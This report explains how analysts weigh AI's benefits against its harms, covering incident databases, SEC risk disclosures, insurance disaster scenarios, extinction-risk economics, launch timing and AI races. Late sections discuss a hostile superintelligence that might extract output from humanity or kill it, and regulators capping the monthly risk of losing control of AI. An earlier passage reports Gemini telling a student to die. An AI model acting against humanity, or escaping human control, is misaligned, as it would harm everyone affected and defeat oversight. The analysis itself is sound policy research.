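Akerlof's argument can still hold for serious decisions, but it is weaker when mistakes do little damage. If a bad bookkeeping tool's mistakes cost £5 instead of £80, picking a tool at random would bring an average gain of £27.50, and even a distrustful customer would buy one. Many everyday uses of chatbots are similar, because the tools are cheap and a bad answer does little harm. People may also use AI because their employer expects it or their colleagues do. Gillespie and colleagues' survey offers some evidence that trust matters too, since people in emerging economies trusted and used AI more than people in rich countries, though other differences between the countries could explain that pattern.

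User counts can therefore miss forgone benefits. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes every day but refuses AI-supported cancer screening is still a regular user. Too much trust also causes losses. In the same survey, about two-thirds of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without checking it, and 56% said AI had led them to make mistakes. Persuading people to trust AI more might get the chatbot user screened, but it would probably also lead to more of these mistakes.

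## How do analysts estimate net impact, and how reliable are the estimates?

Analysts have several ways to estimate whether AI does more good than harm, but each covers only some of the benefits and harms. User numbers are easy to collect, but they don't measure net impact.

| Method | What it estimates | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit analysis | Gains minus losses | A value for every important effect |
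| Break-even analysis | How much harm a measure must prevent to be worth its cost | The cost of the measure and the size of the harm |
| Marginal-harm comparison | The harm AI adds to what other tools would have caused | A similar group without the AI |
| Incident count | How many harmful events people have recorded | Reports of harm |
| Disaster scenario | The loss from an event that has not happened | A detailed scenario and people who can price it |
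| Structured deliberation | Which outcome people prefer once they know the facts | Time, evidence and a fair mix of participants |

### Cost-benefit analysis

Analysts first decide whose gains and losses count, then estimate the size of each item in the ledger set out earlier and give it a monetary value. They give less weight to effects in later years because people generally prefer to have money sooner. At a discount rate of 3.5% a year, £100 received in ten years is worth about £71 today. Finally, they vary the uncertain numbers to see whether the result changes.

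Net benefit is hard to estimate when gains and losses are both large. Suppose an AI system brings gains of £100 million and losses of £90 million, and each figure could be up to 10% higher or lower. The central estimate is a net benefit of £10 million, but the true result could be anything from a net loss of £9 million to a net benefit of £29 million.

Estimates of net impact also depend on the period the analyst chooses. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that companies and countries should aim for the largest net benefit over many years, so one that adopts AI late but has fewer costly incidents can overtake an early adopter. For example, one firm might gain £10 million a year from AI and lose £6 million a year to incidents, while a rival starts two years later, gains the same amount each year and loses only £3 million. The rival's total net benefit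 would overtake the first firm's in the fifth year, but a study that stopped after three years would rank the early adopter first.

Cost-benefit analysis works badly for effects that have no sensible price, such as the distress that fake sexual images cause children.

### Break-even analysis

Analysts often know what a safeguard costs but not how much harm it will prevent, as with the filters and payment delays discussed earlier. In a 2025 report for RAND, Jackson and his colleague David Frelinger applied break-even analysis to AI disasters. According to RAND's *September 11, 2001 Terrorist Attacks* research page, they examined what must be true for the benefits of preventing or responding to AI risks to justify the costs. Jackson notes that they used comparisons with cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters to describe plausible AI incidents that would cost from millions of dollars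 to billions or more.

For a measure that makes one particular disaster less likely:

Reduction in probability needed = cost of the measure ÷ loss from the disaster

Take a hypothetical safety research programme that costs $10 billion.

| Loss from the disaster | Reduction in its probability needed to break even |
|---|---|
| $20 billion | 50 percentage points |
| $100 billion | 10 percentage points |
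| $1 trillion | 1 percentage point |
| $10 trillion | 0.1 percentage points |

The programme could also break even by preventing 200 smaller incidents that would have cost $50 million each.

These thresholds don't show whether the programme would achieve any of the reductions. If a $1 trillion disaster had only a 0.5% chance of happening, the expected loss would be $5 billion, so a $10 billion programme would cost more than it saved on average, even if it eliminated the risk. Break-even analysis can also make a poor choice look acceptable, because a $10 billion programme may pass even when a $1 billion one would prevent the same harm. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies related reasoning to human extinction, which the next section covers.

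### Measuring the harm AI adds

The trials of phishing emails and laboratory work described earlier compare people who have AI with people who have only other tools. That is the best way to measure how much AI improves someone's chance of success. But AI can also change how many people try, or how often, which these trials don't measure.

Suppose fraudsters make 1,000 attempts a year and 2% succeed. With AI they make 1,500 attempts and 3% succeed, so successful frauds rise from 20 to 45, an increase of 25. An experiment would measure only the change in the success rate. An analyst who applied that change to the original 1,000 attempts would count ten added frauds and miss the 15 from the extra attempts.

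Results also go out of date as free models catch up. A marginal-harm comparison counts only harms, so it can't show on its own whether a model is worth releasing.

### How researchers compiled 9,001 AI incidents

Incident databases cover a much wider range of harm than experiments can. People select and describe the incidents in the AI Incident Database and a similar collection called AIAAIC. A third database, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), groups news reports about the same event.

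Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, combined all three. They removed duplicates and screened the OECD's reports for cases where AI had contributed to actual harm. That left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026, about two-thirds of them from the OECD. They counted each harmful event or continuing episode once, together with any lawsuits that followed. Otherwise, a long scandal such as Robodebt could become dozens of incidents.

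An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, labelled each incident with one of 24 types of risk. It also recorded who suffered the harm, whether the harm arose from the system's abilities, from its use or from wider effects on society, and which organisations provided or used the system. It had to support every label with a quotation. Its agreement with a human coder was 0.92 on a sample of 100 incidents, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A second model checked a tenth of the incidents and agreed less often about who had used the system (0.66 to 0.84).

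### What companies told investors about AI risks

Companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must tell investors about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues wanted to know whether these reports had covered the harm that later occurred. Of the 9,001 incidents, 6,771 involved no company that files with the SEC, and another 329 lacked a suitable report from before or after the event, which left 1,901 incidents.

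| Did the company disclose this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

The companies themselves reported only 33 of the incidents, or fewer than 2%.

Companies' reports covered the type of risk involved in 67% of system failures, such as false answers and security flaws, but in only 2% of harms to society as a whole, such as damage to news media or democratic debate. In November 2024, for example, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned investors about that type of risk. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, and Alphabet's reports did not mention that type of risk before or after.

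We would expect this pattern if companies disclose harms mainly when they might have to pay for them. Fraud also fits this explanation, because the victims usually bear the loss and US law largely protects platforms from liability for what other people post. In 42% of fraud incidents, companies never disclosed the type of risk. But the researchers had no data on costs, so they can't rule out that some undisclosed incidents were expensive for the company.

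The share of incidents missing from companies' reports fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. This drop may overstate how much investors learn, because a general sentence about a company's AI could count as disclosing an incident. Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents led a company to add wording about the particular product or harm.

The 1,901 incidents are also a poor guide to which harms are most common. Deliberate misuse made up 43% of the full collection but only 8% of the smaller set, largely because the records often don't identify a company responsible for the AI that criminals used. The smaller set also omits private companies such as OpenAI, which didn't file with the SEC but was linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet.

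### Why a count of incidents is not a rate

To estimate how risky AI is, an analyst has to divide the number of incidents by the number of times people used it, but nobody knows the total number of uses for AI as a whole. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) attributes the recent surge in incidents to wider use of AI. If recorded incidents doubled while use grew fivefold, incidents per use would have fallen by 60%. Waymo's safety record is much easier to judge because the company knows how many miles its taxis have driven.

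Incident counts also rise and fall with press attention. Allmendinger and colleagues warn that the databases over-represent large companies in English-speaking countries. If two companies' AI systems each cause 1,000 incidents a year, but journalists report 5% of them at the famous company and 0.1% at the other, the databases will contain 50 incidents for the first and one for the second.

Statisticians can sometimes estimate how many events are missing by comparing two lists. If one database has 300 incidents, another has 200, and 60 appear in both, the estimated total is:

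300 × 200 ÷ 60 = 1,000

The formula works only if being in one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be in the other. AI databases draw on much of the same news coverage, so they overlap too much and the estimate would be too low.

The Future Society (2026) found that definitions of an incident are inconsistent and that people detect incidents too late. A database that includes near misses, in which something went wrong but nobody was hurt, could have a count many times higher than one that doesn't. Near misses are worth collecting because they can reveal a danger before it causes harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2026) draws on nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries to examine how to handle near misses and when reporting should be compulsory.

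CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes a US government database modelled on an aviation system that lets pilots and others report safety problems in confidence. The database is meant to give insurers the data they need on how often losses happen and how large they are. But many failures would go unreported, so voluntary reports would not give a reliable failure rate, even if companies also disclosed how much people use their systems.

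Published records can reduce harm even when incomplete. Injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial reports, according to research that Allmendinger and colleagues cite.

### The missing prices

Most incident records don't include what the incident cost. *Mapping the unknown* (Alfi and Cone, 2026), written for the consultancy Oxford Economics, states that nobody knows the full financial impact of AI misuse and malfunction because nobody tracks it consistently. If the 9,001 incidents cost an average of $10,000 each, the total would be about $90 million. At an average of $1 million, it would be about $9 billion, and the databases have too little cost data to show which total is closer.

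Oxford Economics and the technology company HCLTech have drafted a system for recording these costs at American financial firms. For each incident, a firm would note what happened, why, the direct and indirect losses, what kind of AI was involved and which part of the business used it. A bank could then separate the money it lost in a faulty trade from the cost of fixing the system and dealing with regulators. The researchers have not yet tested the idea with people in the industry, and banks may be reluctant to share figures that make them look careless.

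### Pricing disasters that have not happened

Better records of past incidents would still reveal little about a new kind of disaster. Past cyberattacks are only a partial guide to the harms AI could cause. CyberCube, which models risks for insurers, points out that AI can cause harm while working as designed, with no attacker involved.

The US government faced a similar lack of data on terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It set up a programme to share extreme losses with insurers, and since 2016 it has asked them each year for information about possible losses. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes a similar exercise for AI.

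Each year, a Treasury office writes a detailed scenario for an imaginary attack. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane full of fuel into data centres in Virginia, while others use malware against a large cloud provider. The office tells insurers the exact location, the types of buildings damaged and that the cloud provider needs up to a week to restore service. Insurers then estimate the property damage, disability claims and other losses, and how much they and the government would each pay. An outside organisation combines the estimates so that the Treasury doesn't see any single company's figures.

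Most insurers have had to take part since 2017, although those with less than $10 million in relevant premiums are exempt. In one modelled attack on nuclear power plants, estimated losses exceeded $240 billion.

An AI disaster scenario might describe a faulty update that makes agents at thousands of companies send payments to the wrong accounts for two days. Insurers know how to estimate the cost of interrupted business and lost money, even if they have never seen AI cause such losses on that scale. Carpenter and colleagues also consider the scenarios useful in themselves, because people who think through a disaster in detail may notice ways to prevent it.

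The terrorism programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year. At $7 million, a similar exercise for AI would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster by 0.07 percentage points. This calculation excludes the time insurers spend answering and the cost of any safeguards the exercise leads to.

The exercise estimates how much a disaster would cost but not how likely it is. Carpenter and colleagues think the discipline of insurance would calm exaggerated fears about AI, and it could correct an inflated estimate of the damage. But insurers price the scenario they are given, so even a very unlikely scenario would get a serious-looking cost estimate.

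Insurers also know most about the losses their policies cover, which exclude much of the distress and many uninsured people's losses. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that AI disasters could spread around the world and set off other disasters, while the terrorism exercise covers one limited event.

### What official impact assessments require

Governments also want organisations to assess some AI systems before using them. These assessments don't always cover benefits as carefully as risks.

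The EU's AI Act requires public bodies and some companies to complete an assessment before using high-risk systems. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, who it could affect, and how it might harm those people's rights. They must also explain how people will oversee it and what will happen if something goes wrong. They do not have to estimate the benefits. Canada's federal government has officials fill out a questionnaire that covers expected benefits and alternatives, but the resulting score mainly reflects risk.

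White House rules from 2025 require US government agencies to state the expected benefit of AI that could seriously affect people's rights or safety, and to support that statement with measurements or a qualitative analysis. Agencies must also address possible harms and costs, and get an independent review.

An assessment that leaves out benefits can lead to bad decisions. A hospital might reject a diagnostic tool because it misses five cancers in every 1,000 scans, without noticing that its doctors currently miss eight. But the officials who estimate benefits often want the project to go ahead. Robodebt's supporters, for example, promised large savings. An independent reviewer therefore needs the power to question the expected gains as well as the risks.

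### When people disagree about what matters

People who accept the same facts can still disagree. One person may want the most accurate hiring system available, while another thinks that anyone refused a job deserves an explanation.

In 2021, van der Veer and colleagues described how two British citizens' juries weighed the accuracy of AI systems against their ability to explain decisions. Each jury had 18 members of the public, who met for five days, heard evidence and voted on systems with different mixes of the two. Jurors preferred accuracy in two medical cases, but in recruitment and criminal justice they thought explanations mattered at least as much. An analyst who assigned explanations the same value in every setting would have missed that difference.

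Citizens' juries can't determine how often a system will fail, and a jury of 36 people can't represent a whole country. Jurors' conclusions may also depend on which experts they hear. But the jurors' reasons are useful to a government choosing between two options with similar estimated net benefits.

Experts can also deliberate through a Delphi study, in which they answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and can then change their minds. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* reports one with 24 American experts, who judged 11 kinds of measure over three rounds in early 2025. They had limited hope for most of the measures and grew more sceptical as the study went on. Their agreement doesn't prove that the measures would fail, and they gave their answers before the serious incidents and government interventions of 2026.

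### Two methods applied to the same phone line

Suppose nurses on a health service's medical advice line answer 2 million calls a year and give seriously harmful advice in 400 of them. An AI system then replaces the nurses, and the number of harmful calls falls to 300.

The health service does a cost-benefit analysis. It values each of the 100 avoided cases at £50,000, which comes to £5 million. Lower staff costs and shorter waits are worth £12 million, and running and monitoring the AI costs £7 million:

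£5 million + £12 million − £7 million = £10 million a year

A campaign group looks at incident databases instead. Journalists have reported 30 of the AI's 300 harmful answers, so recorded AI incidents on the phone line have risen from zero to 30. The databases never included the nurses' 400 mistakes because no AI was involved. The group concludes that the AI has made the service more dangerous, although harm has fallen by a quarter.

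The cost-benefit analysis is the better guide to total harm, but the incident reports may contain information that was left out of it. Suppose that many of the reports involve callers with strong accents. The health service checks its records and finds that, although cases of harmful advice have fallen overall, these callers now receive it 120 times a year, up from 50. The figure for everyone else has dropped from 350 to 180.

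Sending callers with strong accents back to nurses would avoid 70 harmful answers, worth £3.5 million at the same value per case. On financial grounds alone, the change is worthwhile if the extra nurses cost less than that. A citizens' jury might support it even if they cost more, because the health service would otherwise be saving money by giving worse service to people whose accents the system handles poorly.

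Neither the original analysis nor the incident count includes the risk of a disaster that hasn't happened yet. For example, a hypothetical faulty update might give every caller with chest pain the wrong advice for a day, causing £400 million of harm. The original £10 million net benefit would disappear if the yearly chance of such an update were 2.5% or more. The health service couldn't rule out that level of risk after a few years without such a disaster, because even if the yearly chance were 5%, there would be a 60% chance of going ten years without one.

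## Could frequent accidents or one catastrophe outweigh the gains?

The phone line in the last example could lose its whole benefit through a steady rise in bad advice or through a single faulty update. AI as a whole could also lose its net benefit through frequent accidents or one catastrophe, but the evidence on the two is very different. People can count ordinary accidents and learn from them, but estimates of the risk of human extinction rest on theory and expert opinion because it has never happened.

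### Why some systems keep having accidents

In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, such as nuclear power stations. In a complex system, small failures can combine in ways no designer foresaw, as when one fault starts a fire and another silences the alarm. In a tightly coupled system, processes run fast and are hard to stop, so one failure quickly causes the next. A university is complex, but its mistakes rarely spread because it has time and spare capacity. Adding another alarm to a system that is both complex and tightly coupled may not help much, because the alarm is one more part that can interact with the rest.

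Jackson expects "normal AI accidents" for the same reason, since companies are adding fast, unpredictable agents to already complex systems. An accident that didn't involve AI gives an idea of the scale. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, and people had to repair them by hand. It cost American firms more than $5 billion and the world about $13 billion.

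Perrow's theory implies that companies should loosen the connections between systems. Jackson suggests limiting how many orders an agent can place in an hour, so that an agent that orders a part thousands of times by mistake does little damage before someone notices. He also wants power grids and other essential services to remain able to run without AI. But many of the most valuable uses of AI depend on speed and close connections, so these measures would reduce the gains.

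The theory explains why accidents can't be eliminated, but it doesn't predict how often they will happen or how much harm they will do. Airliners are complex and tightly coupled too, yet flying has become far safer over the decades.

### Jackson's four scenarios

Jackson describes four possible futures in which AI brings large benefits but does different amounts of damage. He gives no totals, so the numbers below are invented, with benefits set at 100 in each future.

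| Scenario | Damage from AI | Costs | Net benefit | Net benefit if costs fall by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large net benefit | Mostly small, local incidents | 10 | 90 | 90.5 |
| Small net benefit | Larger or more frequent incidents, some of which spread | 98 | 2 | 6.9 |
| Small net cost | Frequent major disruption across industries or countries | 102 | −2 | 3.1 |
| Large net cost | Near-catastrophic damage, but not extinction | 200 | −100 | −90 |

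In the third scenario, a 5% cut in costs turns a loss of 2 into a gain of about 3. Jackson uses the same 5% cost advantage to illustrate his argument that late adopters can overtake early ones.

The result depends on costs and benefits being almost equal. If costs were 120 and benefits 100, costs would have to fall by 17% before AI broke even. The cut must also cost less than it saves. If half of the original 102 in costs came from other people's accidents, a company that reduced only its own accident costs by 5% would have a gain of 0.55.

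The scenarios are illustrations, and Jackson gives no probabilities for them. He considers the first the likely best case, because AI accidents so far have caused fairly small losses and have mostly harmed the people or organisations responsible. American figures from earlier sections also look closer to the first scenario than to the third. Consumer surplus is about $183 billion a year, and the full cost of AI-enabled fraud is perhaps $23 billion. Other losses would have to reach $160 billion a year to cancel the remaining surplus, equivalent to about 32 CrowdStrike failures a year in the United States alone. However, nobody has added up the losses from AI errors and cyberattacks, and they could grow quickly as agents get access to more important systems.

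### How much extinction risk would faster growth justify?

Extinction is different because no later gains could make up for it. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for much faster growth. In his simplest model, AI raises living standards by 10% a year, five times the usual American rate, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance that everyone dies.

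The values that the US government places on preventing deaths imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000. That is roughly six times what an average American consumes in a year. A 1% risk therefore costs the equivalent of 6% of consumption, while growth adds 10%, so people should keep using AI. In general, they should continue as long as:

Yearly growth ÷ yearly extinction risk > value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption

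On Jones's figures, the left side is 10 and the right side starts at 6. The right side rises as people become richer, because extra consumption matters less to them compared with staying alive. They should stop when the right side reaches 10.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly people tire of extra wealth. With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, whether someone starts with $10,000 or $10 million. The value of life then rises so slowly that people should continue until they are 55 times richer, which takes 40 years. The chance of extinction over that time is:

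1 − e^(−0.01 × 40) = 33%

So someone with logarithmic utility should accept about a one-in-three chance that everyone dies.

Economists often assume that people are more risk-averse than this. Their measure of risk aversion is 1 for logarithmic utility and rises as extra wealth loses its value faster. When risk aversion is 2, wellbeing has an upper limit. If an average American's wellbeing today is 6 on the model's scale, infinite wealth would raise it only to 7, and people should stop after 4.5 years, having accepted a 4% risk. When risk aversion is 3, they should stop after 2.4 years, having accepted a 2% risk.

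### Why longer lives raise the limit

Jones also considers a single gamble, in which all the extinction risk comes when people adopt AI. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

| Risk aversion | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite wealth at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves death rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

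In a 2025 talk, Jones put the limit on acceptable extinction risk at 2% or less for 10% growth, at both of the higher levels of risk aversion. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) also finds that people should tolerate very little extinction risk once risk aversion exceeds 1, however much AI speeds up growth. It uses a measure of wellbeing similar to Jones's, so it doesn't test whether that measure is right.

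Longer lives change the result because extra years lose value more slowly than extra consumption does. In Jones's model, halving the death rate would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Jones gives later years less weight, so the value of the future rises from the equivalent of 50 years to 67. That gain alone would justify an extinction risk of up to 25%, since a 75% chance of 67 years is worth about the same as 50 years for certain.

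These limits depend heavily on the assumptions. The one-in-three result assumes a yearly risk of 1%, a figure Jones made up to illustrate the model. At 2%, the left side of the condition would be 5, less than 6, and even people with logarithmic utility should stop at once. The growth rate matters just as much. If AI added only the 0.66% over ten years that Acemoglu estimates for productivity, a yearly extinction risk of about 1 in 9,000 would be too high. However, Jones thinks small gains and large risks are unlikely to occur together, because AI powerful enough to transform the economy is also the kind most likely to be dangerous.

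The higher limits for longer lives assume that death rates would never improve without the dangerous AI. If ordinary medicine or safer, specialised AI could also halve death rates, the longer lives would no longer justify the extra risk. Giving more weight to the future makes this assumption more important. For infinite wealth and a risk aversion of 2, the extra weight lowers the limit from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI leaves death rates unchanged, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI halves them.

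People would also disagree about when to stop. At a risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption and should want to continue. Someone who consumes twice the average values it at 13 years and should want to stop immediately. A single limit would therefore expose some people to too much risk and leave others with too little growth.

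Jones's model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people think extinction is much worse because it would also prevent all future generations from existing, and that view would lower the limits.

### Would a hostile superintelligence kill everyone?

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, questions whether a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) would destroy humanity just because it didn't care about people. If it wanted things that people produce, it might gain more by taking some of their output every year than by killing them. It would have to take less if people could move to a rival AI's territory. Even an AI with no interest in humanity's future might pay in advance for goods that people could refuse to make.

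In Thompson's model, the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish or escape the AI and the AI ignores its own future gains. But the argument works only as long as the AI needs human work. If machines could do everything more cheaply, people would have nothing to withhold. People could also survive in misery, so reducing the chance of extinction wouldn't necessarily reduce the chance of catastrophe by the same amount.

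### How much is it worth spending to reduce the risk?

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the $10 million that American policymakers use as the value of a statistical life. Removing a 1% risk of death is then worth:

$10 million × 1% = $100,000 per person

That is more than annual US GDP per person, which is about $85,000. If the danger is spread over the next 10 to 20 years, removing it could be worth 5–10% of income each year. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which killed about 0.3% of those it infected.

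Spending may not remove the whole risk, so Jones adds estimates of how well it works. In his central case, the extinction risk is 1% and half of it is avoidable. Spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the avoidable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

Jones also ran the calculation 10 million times with different values, including extinction risks between 0% and 2%. Spending at least 1% of GDP a year (about $340 billion for the US today) was justified in 65% of the runs, and the average justified amount was 8.1%. These results include only the benefit to people alive today.

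In 33% of the runs, the best amount to spend on safety was nothing. This happened when the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. For example, no safety spending would be worthwhile if it were only a fifth as effective as in the central case.

The 65% is the share of runs that favoured a large safety programme when Jones treated every value in his chosen ranges as equally likely. He had no measurements of how much extinction risk a given amount of research removes, so the figure is not the probability that such a programme would be worth its cost.

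A break-even calculation needs fewer assumptions. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years would cost about $8,500 per person. At $10 million per expected death prevented, the spending breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by 0.085 percentage points, about a twelfth of a 1% risk. In surveys, AI researchers typically put the risk at 5% or 10%. The required reduction would be a much smaller share of a risk that size. But those estimates are opinions about an unprecedented event, and a larger risk isn't necessarily easier to reduce.

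### When is it better to wait?

Societies can also reduce risk by adopting AI more slowly. According to Jones's summary of their work, Acemoglu and the economist Todd Lensman found that delay can be the best policy for a technology with large benefits and large, irreversible harms.

A hypothetical AI system shows why irreversibility matters. It would bring £10 million a year for ten years, but it has a 30% chance of being unsafe, in which case it would do £200 million of damage.

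| Situation | Average result if launched now | Average result after waiting a year |
|---|---|---|
| Damage is permanent, and a year of testing shows whether the system is safe | £40 million | £63 million |
| Damage is permanent, and testing shows nothing | £40 million | £30 million |
| Testing works, but the owner could also stop after a year of use with only £20 million of damage | £67 million | £63 million |

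In the first row, launching now has a positive expected value, but waiting is better because the owner can cancel an unsafe system. In the second row, society loses a year of benefits and learns nothing from the delay. The main weakness of the case for waiting is that some problems appear only when people use a system. A small trial may then be better than a full launch or a halt, as it was for Sweden's AI-supported breast screening.

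### The cost of delay in lives

About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that developing superintelligence is therefore more like risky surgery for a fatal illness than like Russian roulette.

Bostrom assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they might live for 1,400 more. Launching it immediately would increase average life expectancy if:

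(1 − chance that everyone dies) × 1,400 > 40

The left side is larger as long as the chance of death is below 97%. With an extension of only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Waiting could make AI safer, so this doesn't mean that Bostrom favours launching immediately at a 97% risk. The table illustrates the trade-off with invented numbers. The risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by a quarter each year, while 2.5% of people die each year from other causes.

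| Years of waiting | Risk at launch | Chance of surviving both the wait and the launch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 15% | 82.9% |
| 3 | 8.4% | 84.9% |
| 5 | 4.7% | 83.9% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 76.8% |

The best wait in this case is three years, because each extra year after that would lead to more deaths than it prevents. In Bostrom's own models, the best wait is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. In many of them, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it widely, because researchers can learn most once they have the finished system to study. The pause can be shorter if safety tests succeed and longer if they fail.

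The argument's weakest assumption is that only people alive today matter. Bostrom says that an overall judgement would have to include other factors, and that he left out the goal of minimising the risk to humanity's whole future. Anyone who cares about future generations has reason to wait longer. Bostrom accepts that the same is true of parents who worry more about their children's lives than their own. Under the simple formula, it would also be acceptable to kill 97% of people for certain so that the rest could live slightly more than 1,400 years, which most people would reject.

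The 1,400-year figure is also a guess about medicine that doesn't exist. If doctors found a way to slow ageing without superintelligence, far fewer people would die during a delay. Bostrom calculates that if age-related decline fell by 90%, fewer people could die during a 50-year wait than would die during a ten-year wait now. Old and seriously ill people would still have reason to want an earlier launch than young and healthy people would.

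### Why competitors may launch too early

Companies might not wait for the best date even if everyone agreed on it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models a race between two rivals in which the winner takes nearly everything and a catastrophe harms both equally.

In a simplified version, the first company to launch gains £20 billion, and the launch has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Each company assumes that if it waits, the other will launch.

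| Cost of a catastrophe to each company | Average result of launching first | Average result if the rival launches first | Advantage of launching |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100 billion | £10 billion | −£10 billion | £20 billion |
| £300 billion | −£10 billion | −£30 billion | £20 billion |

When the catastrophe is three times as costly, both companies are better off if neither launches. But each still gains £20 billion by going first, because it faces the same cost from the catastrophe whichever company launches.

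Tan proposes making the company that launches pay for the damage, or making the winner share its gains. If the two companies in the example split the £20 billion equally, neither would have a reason to hurry. Liability is harder to enforce, since no company could pay for a global catastrophe and nobody would be alive to collect after human extinction. Tan argues that liability could still discourage a reckless launch, because the same failures could cause smaller disasters, after which survivors could sue.

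The harm from a catastrophe cancels out only if the rival is certain to launch. In the second row of the table, waiting would be the better choice if it gave more than a two-thirds chance that the rival would also hold back. In a 2025 RAND model that Tan cites, rivals can cooperate when the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first. That model applies before a race begins, whereas Tan's applies once it is under way.

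In practice, AI competition hasn't looked like a race with one winner so far, as Kimi K3 caught up with Fable 5 on many benchmarks within weeks. Tan predicts that smaller disasters won't slow the race. OpenAI's pauses in training are some evidence against this, although they lasted less than a month in total.

### Can regulators limit both danger and delay?

A government that wants to slow AI may fear that a rival country will overtake it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines whether regulators could promise to limit both the monthly risk of losing control of AI and how far development falls behind schedule. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested a risk limit of 1% per company per month. Even at that limit, if three companies each ran an independent risk for 18 months, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 42%.

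Gan's example uses a slightly looser limit. It covers the period from AI that can fully automate programming to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything, which would take 18 months at full speed. Regulators allow up to 12 months of delay. The final model would be 57 times too dangerous without safety research, so researchers must halve its risk almost six times. If they used all of the company's computing power, each halving would take 2.9 months:

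5.8 × 2.9 = about 17 months

That fits within the 30 months available. But if safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, it would be impossible to keep both promises.

Under the plan Gan studies most closely, a company does only safety research for up to a year and then follows its original development schedule. Computing power keeps growing during that time, so the company can later do its planned capability research with an eighth of its computers instead of half and use the rest for safety. The plan works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At that level, it lowers the chance of catastrophe to 8%, compared with 75% at full speed in the main example. Users lose 13% of the value they would have gotten from AI over five years.

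The 75% is the AI Futures Project's judgement, and other forecasts are far lower. Gan finds that starting from a lower risk, with a proportionally lower limit, doesn't change how productive safety research must be. The harder problem is that nobody has measured that productivity, and an inspector can't tell from a model's catastrophe-free record whether its monthly risk is 1% or 5%. The example also assumes that the company obeys the rules.

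Keeping both promises might still leave too much risk. If losing control meant extinction, the remaining 8% risk would exceed Jones's limits of 4.9% and 1.9% for risk-averse people, unless AI also greatly lengthened their lives.
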